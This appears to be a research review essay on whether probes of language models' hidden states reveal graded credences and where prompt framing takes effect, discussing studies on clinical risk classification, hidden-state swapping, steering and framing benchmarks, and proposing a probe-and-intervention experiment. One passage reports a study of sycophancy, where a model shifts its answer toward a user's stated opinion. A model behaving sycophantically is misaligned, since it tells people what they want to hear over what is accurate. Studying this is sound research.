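Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle whose predictions are always wrong. The forecaster can be accurate by reversing each prediction, but the reversed forecasts are not the uncle's opinions, and he doesn't buy shares based on them. A probe's output can likewise be accurate without the model using it, in which case it fails the use standard for beliefs.

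The method without labels is even less suited to measuring credences. For a statement and its negation with probabilities p₊ and p₋, it trains the probe to minimise

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

Outputs of 0.60 and 0.40 sum to 1, so the first term is zero, but the second is 0.16. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 reduce the total to 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards near-certainty even if the model's credence is 0.60.

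*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a graded measure. It uses a probe from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) that divides its probability between "true", "false" and "neither", so a low score for "true" doesn't necessarily mean the model takes the statement to be false. The probability threshold for belief varies with the model, the subject and the probe, so 0.70 in one model can't be compared directly with 0.70 in another. The study treats its probabilities as estimates drawn from hidden states, not as direct observations of a credence.

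To show that a probe measures a model's credence, researchers would need cases where the evidence supports a number between 0 and 1. Clinical-risk probes do target something that comes in degrees. A prompt might describe 20 treated patients one by one, 12 of whom recovered, without giving a percentage. The probe should give about 0.60 for "the next patient will recover" and about 0.40 for "the next patient will not recover", even if it was trained only on sentences about recovery. It should also reflect the model's errors. If the model consistently bets as though the chance of recovery were 0.70, a probe that gives 0.70 is more likely to have found the model's credence, while one that gives 0.60 is tracking the evidence in the prompt.

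## Where in the model's computation the frame takes effect

A model's choices alone can't show whether a frame changes its estimate or only how the model uses that estimate. Researchers could distinguish the two if they could read the estimate from the model's hidden states before it answers. Several studies in 2026 looked inside models while varying how they presented a problem. None used gain and loss wordings like those that produced Chandramouli and Gernand's large framing gaps, but their methods and mistakes are directly relevant to studying such gaps.

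### Diabetes risk and the cost of errors

The closest experiment appeared in September in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026). Four models received the records of 768 women, including age, body mass index and blood glucose, and had to classify each woman's risk of developing diabetes as high or low. Most prompts also compared the costs of the two possible errors. In some, missing a future case was up to 20 times as costly as a false alarm, and in others the reverse was true.

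Liu and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each prompt, in every layer, to predict whether the woman developed diabetes, which error the prompt made worse, and which answer the model gave. The diabetes probe's best AUC was between 0.81 and 0.83, about as good as standard statistical classifiers achieve on these data. In Llama 3.1 70B, the probe for the worse error was perfect for the first 30 layers, partly because the two kinds of prompt contain different text. Its AUC then fell by nearly 20% at about the layer where the other two probes reached their best scores. Liu and colleagues see this as consistent with the model combining the risk of diabetes and the severity of the errors at that point.

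The answers often did not change as they should have when the penalties for errors changed. A higher penalty for missed cases should make "high" more likely, and a higher penalty for false alarms should make it less likely. The table shows the average change in the log odds of "high" in the two larger models when the stated ratio rose from 2 to 20.

| Wording of the cost ratio | Llama 3.1 70B: misses costlier (should rise) | Llama 3.1 70B: false alarms costlier (should fall) | Qwen 2.5 32B: misses costlier (should rise) | Qwen 2.5 32B: false alarms costlier (should fall) |
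|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error has X times the cost of the other | +0.71 | −0.24 | +0.46 | −0.67 |
| One error is X times as costly | +0.18 | +0.04 | +0.15 | +0.26 |
| One error is X-fold more serious | −0.14 | −0.22 | −1.45 | +0.08 |

Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording produced the right pattern. Both used the first wording, and the two smaller models failed with every wording. Suppose Qwen 2.5 32B has a 50% chance of answering "high" for a patient when a miss is twice as bad. Making a miss 20 times as bad would raise that chance to about 61% with the first wording and cut it to about 19% with the third.

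The models were prompted to classify a patient's risk, not to decide on treatment. Since that risk doesn't depend on the cost of a mistake, a model could reasonably ignore the costs, but these models often responded to them in the wrong direction. Their hidden states suggest why. When the cost ratio rose in Llama 3.1 70B, between 68% and 94% of the resulting change in hidden states was the same whichever error was costlier. The change therefore mostly reflected the larger number, and much less what that number meant for the decision.

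Even a statement that both errors were equally serious made all four models less likely to answer "high". In Llama 3.1 70B, the median drop in log odds was 1.125, which would lower a 50% chance to about 25%. This shift may be reasonable, because when the prompt didn't mention how serious the errors were, the models answered "high" for between 51% and 72% of the women who did not develop diabetes. Rates that high would make sense if missed cases were much worse than false alarms.

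### Whether the estimate of risk stayed the same

If the costs affected only the decision, the model's internal risk estimate for each patient should have been the same whichever error was costlier. Liu and colleagues did not show that it was. Their risk probes had similar AUCs with and without the cost text, but AUC measures only ranking, so it would have stayed the same even if the cost text had doubled the model's internal estimate of every patient's odds of diabetes.

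The researchers apparently trained one risk probe on the prompts with costs, regardless of which error was costlier. Its success suggests that a single direction ranks patients fairly well in both cases. But they did not compare each patient's score between the two cases, or train a probe on one and test it on the other. They also did not report whether the scores stayed the same across the three wordings. That would be a closer test of framing, because changing "times as costly" to "-fold more serious" should make little difference. Changing the cost ratio changes the stakes, so a good decision-maker should change some of its answers.

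The probe also learned to predict who developed diabetes rather than the model's own prediction of who would. A probe could estimate a woman's risk from hidden states that merely recorded her glucose, age and body mass index, even if the model never computed that risk.

In the example that Liu and colleagues print, the patient's record comes before the sentence about costs, so the hidden states at the words of the record can't reflect the costs. If the model formed an estimate while processing the record, the costs could have altered only what it computed afterwards. The probes use only hidden states from the end of the prompt, after both the record and the costs have appeared.

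### Swapping hidden states between two prompts

Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so their results can't show which hidden states caused the answers. Gao, Liu and colleagues did intervene in *StateSwap* (2026). They gave Qwen 2.5 7B and GLM-4 9B multiple-choice questions in two versions, one asking for the correct option and the other for the incorrect ones. They ended every prompt with a new marker that had no learned meaning, so that its hidden state could collect information from the preceding text. In Qwen, the marker's hidden states for the two versions overlapped in the early layers, separated clearly in the middle layers and were less distinct in the late layers.

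Gao and colleagues then copied the marker's hidden state from each version into the other, in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen and 21 to 40 of GLM. They measured agreement as the share of questions a model got right in both versions, out of those it got right in at least one. On 17 subjects from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, agreement rose from 73.0% to 78.2% for GLM but only from 75.5% to 76.6% for Qwen. On Chinese medical exam questions, it rose by between three and four percentage points for both models.

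It is more likely that each run combined its own reading of the question with information from the other version than that the copied state carried the whole effect of the prompt. If the copied state had carried the whole effect, the two versions would have traded answers, and agreement between them would not have risen. GLM's accuracy would have gone from 66.5% to 68.7% in the version asking for the correct option, and from 68.7% to 66.5% in the other. Instead, accuracy rose in both, to 69.2% and 72.4% respectively.

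The content of the copied state mattered, since replacing it with zeros or random numbers disrupted the responses much more than copying the state from the other version did. But moving the marker to other positions made more than 95% of the responses incoherent or irrelevant, so the technique depends heavily on the exact arrangement of the prompt.

The separate hidden states are also weak evidence of separate credences, because the prompts set different tasks. A model that is certain the answer is B must reply "B" to one prompt and "A, C and D" to the other, so its hidden states must differ at some point before it answers, even if its belief is the same. A gain-loss experiment could avoid this problem by asking for the same response in both versions, such as whether to recommend the treatment.

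### A signal that the model may not use

In *Representation Without Control* (May 2026), Walsh and Barkett were able to read a frame from a model's hidden states but largely failed to use it to change the model's behaviour. They studied the realization effect, a finding about how people gamble after wins and losses. A gambler who is down 100 francs but still playing has a paper loss, which becomes a realized loss once the account is settled. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realized one. The 25 language models in the study responded to the distinction, but not as people do. For example, they tended to bet more after larger realized losses.

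Walsh and Barkett then averaged Gemma 3 4B's hidden states at layer 18 over 756 prompts about paper outcomes and, separately, over 756 matching prompts about realized ones. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction. In new pairs of prompts, the realized version lay further along this direction between 75% and 93% of the time, depending on the set of pairs.

If the model used this signal to decide how much to bet, pushing its hidden states towards "realized" and towards "paper" should have moved its bets in opposite directions. On a scale from 1 to 1,000 francs, a push of 50 units towards "realized" raised the average bet by 7 francs, but an equal push towards "paper" also raised it, by 12. The median change was zero at every strength. Natural variation in the signal did not predict the bets either. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the difference in signal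 and the difference in bet was only 0.07.

A probe learns its own weights, so it can find information that the model doesn't use for a particular answer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) notes that every component reading a hidden state begins with a learned linear step, much like a linear probe. Anything such a probe can read is therefore also available to the rest of the model. But training fixed the weights of those components, and the ones that determine the size of a bet may give almost no weight to the direction the probe found. The model could still use the same information elsewhere, for example if it later had to explain whether the gambler had settled the account.

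Still, the steering method may have been too weak. To check this, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each outcome as paper or realized, which the direction should affect if it affects anything. A push of 100 units towards "realized" raised the share of "realized" labels only from 14% to 20%, and some of these prompts mistakenly contained the instruction twice. The experiment also covered only one layer of one small model and steered only at the latest word position.

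*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) had models predict sequences generated by a process with hidden stages, where an ideal observer would assign a definite probability to each stage. A linear probe could recover these probabilities accurately from OLMo 2 1B, but interventions on them failed, even when the researchers replaced the entire hidden state. The information was graded, as a credence should be, but there was no evidence that the model relied on it in that form.

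### Probes that respond to the words

For *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) wrote 653 descriptions of mild emotional difficulties, each in six versions. One was a plain statement, another resembled a clinical note ("Patient reports general emotional uncertainty"), and others mentioned an institution or possible consequences. Seven small models responded, and the researchers recorded whether each reply was restrained or interpretive, meaning that it went beyond what the person had said about their state. Compared with the plain statement, the clinical wording multiplied the odds of an interpretive reply by about six.

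The researchers trained probes to predict the type of reply from the hidden states in five versions, then tested them on the sixth. The probes were 73% to 83% accurate, where guessing would score 50%. But a simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the prompts scored 89% to 94%, so much of the probes' accuracy could have come from the wording itself.

The comparison is uneven, because the word-based classifier apparently saw examples of every version during training. Testing it on an unseen version as well would show how much the hidden states add. A more serious problem is that the researchers took the hidden states from the last word of the finished reply. By then the model had written the restrained or interpretive text, so a probe could succeed by recognising the reply's style. To study what caused that style, they would have needed hidden states from before the reply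 began.

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in their first attempt. They were looking for directions in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B that correspond to biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number or by the order of options. Their first probes were more than 99% accurate, but only because one set of prompts contained an instruction to think objectively and the other did not. In a second version, every prompt had an instruction of the same form about the same mental shortcut, with half describing it as useful and half as unreliable.

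The new probes averaged 97.8% accuracy. They still distinguish two instructions that differ in wording and meaning, so their accuracy doesn't show that the models represent their own bias. The important test in a framing experiment is whether a probe for the patient's risk gives the same reading in both frames, not whether a probe can tell the frames apart.

### Late effects and attempts to remove them

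If a frame acts on the decision, its effect might appear mainly in a model's later layers. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern with FRAGILE, a benchmark of about 24,000 two-option scenarios about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicting personal obligations. They rewrote the scenarios to emphasise different values, describe the options' consequences as immediate or distant, or make an option more vivid.

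On average, these frames flipped 28.6% of decisions by three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Paraphrasing without changing the frame flipped between 11% and 23% on average, depending on the model and the part of the text rewritten, so framing explains only part of the 28.6%. Vivid wording flipped no more decisions than paraphrasing did. Emphasising different values had the largest effect, at 36% to 47%, but it may also have changed what the text conveyed. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate".

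Hwang and colleagues traced the effect through the layers with a method called the logit lens. It takes the model's last step, which turns a hidden state into scores for the next token, and applies it to hidden states from earlier layers. Cases where the decision flipped diverged from the others mainly in the middle-to-late layers. However, the researchers measured the model's preference between the two options, which may not form until late regardless of the frame. A frame could have changed an estimate in an early layer without affecting that preference until much later.

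Replacing a hidden state near the end of a network should change the answer no matter where the frame first took effect, because a hidden state there largely determines the next word. This limits what *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) can show about where a frame takes effect. The paper studied sycophancy by adding a user's opinion to the prompt. Copying a hidden state from a run without the opinion into a run with it reduced sycophancy, and copying in the other direction induced it. But the copied states came from layer 32 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 27 of Qwen 2.5 7B, at or next to the end of each network.

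Hwang and colleagues also tried to make decisions more stable, but simple methods made them less so. Telling the three models to evaluate the options objectively raised each model's flip rate to between 51% and 53%. With two options, unrelated answers would differ about half the time, so the instruction may have made the decisions nearly arbitrary rather than strengthened the frame's effect.

Their own method worked better. It prompted the model to rely on its core values, added a direction derived from the model's description of those values, and removed directions associated with time and vividness. The overall flip rate fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral 7B. Changes to the prompt and hidden states can therefore reduce framing effects, but this does not show that the method uncovered a stable estimate, because making a model less responsive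 to everything in the scenario would also reduce flips.

The steering results in *CogBias* need similar caution. Huang and colleagues cut the rate of biased answers by 26% to 32% by subtracting the directions they had found. However, subtracting random directions also reduced bias, and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. A direction learned for one family of biases worked almost as well on the others. In Qwen, steering against errors of judgement also lowered scores on 25 unrelated tests by an average of 19 percentage points. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from disturbing the model's usual processing rather than removing a specific bias.

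### An experiment that could locate the effect

No published study seems to have trained a probe to estimate the degree of risk in one frame, tested it in the other, and shown that the signal it detects affects the model's answers. Such an experiment would need patient records that state no probabilities, and prompts that differ only in whether they describe the outcome as recovery or failure to recover. Each kind of error would need to have the same consequences under both prompts.

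Researchers would first ask the model to estimate many patients' chances of recovery, average its estimates for each patient over several neutral wordings, and train a linear probe to predict these averages from hidden states in the gain frame. Earlier studies have also used a model's own responses in this way. *Utility Engineering* (2025) trained linear probes to predict how much a model valued different outcomes, as inferred from its own preferences, and the probes were more accurate for larger models. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) built steering directions for Gemma 2 9B from that model's choices about risk.

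The researchers would then apply the same probe to the loss frame without retraining it. Suppose the probe gives 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70 for three patients' chances of recovery in the gain frame, and the model recommends treatment less often in the loss frame. The probe's outputs in the loss frame could help explain why.

| Where the frame acts | Possible readings in the loss frame | Effect of copying the loss-frame estimate into a gain-frame run |
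|---|---|---|
| Only on the decision | 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 | The recommendation stays the same |
| On the estimate, halving every patient's odds | 0.25, 0.38, 0.54 | The recommendation moves towards the one in the loss frame |
| On the probe's reading, but not on the estimate | 0.25, 0.38, 0.54 | The recommendation stays the same |
| On each answer separately, with no stable estimate | 0.60, 0.35, 0.50 | No consistent effect |

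The second and third rows have identical readings because words such as "fail" could shift a probe's reading without changing anything the model uses. This is a real possibility, since some truth probes perform badly when the wording changes. Only an intervention can distinguish the two rows. Researchers could copy only the part of the loss-frame hidden state that lies along the probe's direction into the gain-frame run, then repeat the test by copying everything except that part. If only the second swap changed the recommendation, the frame would be acting through something other than the estimate the probe reads.

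New evidence would separately check the scale. Suppose the researchers add a test result that is four times as likely in patients who will recover as in those who will not. This should multiply the odds of recovery by four in either frame, which adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the log odds. A reading of 0.40 should rise to 0.73, and one of 0.25 to 0.57. If the log odds moved by different amounts in the two frames, the probe would not be measuring the same thing in both.

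The experiment would also need safeguards against the problems in earlier work. A classifier that uses only words should be tested on the same unseen frame as the probe. Random changes of the same size as the intervention should have little effect on the recommendation. Raising the internal estimate should raise the stated chance of recovery and lower the stated chance of failure. Otherwise, a null result could just mean that the intervention was too weak. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that researchers should specify which intervention would support a causal claim and what change in output they expect from it.

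A successful intervention could also mislead. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common techniques often push hidden states outside the range that a model normally produces. The model's response may then reveal little about how it ordinarily works. Copying values that occur naturally in other patients' cases would reduce this risk but not remove it, because combining part of one hidden state with the rest of another can still create a state that never occurs in normal use.

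To find where the effect begins, the researchers would repeat the swaps at each layer and at different points in the text. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) similarly traces the internal pathways through which an irrelevant number pulls a model's estimate towards it, an effect known as anchoring. In the framing experiment, half of the prompts should mention recovery or failure before the patient's record and half only after it. When the frame comes last, it can't affect how the model reads the record. An equally large framing gap in both orders would therefore suggest that the frame takes effect after the model has read the record.

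Reasoning models may write an estimate such as "about a 40% chance" before making a recommendation. Changing the hidden state after that sentence might have little effect if the model could still use the written number. Researchers would have to intervene before the model wrote the estimate, or change the written number and the hidden state together.
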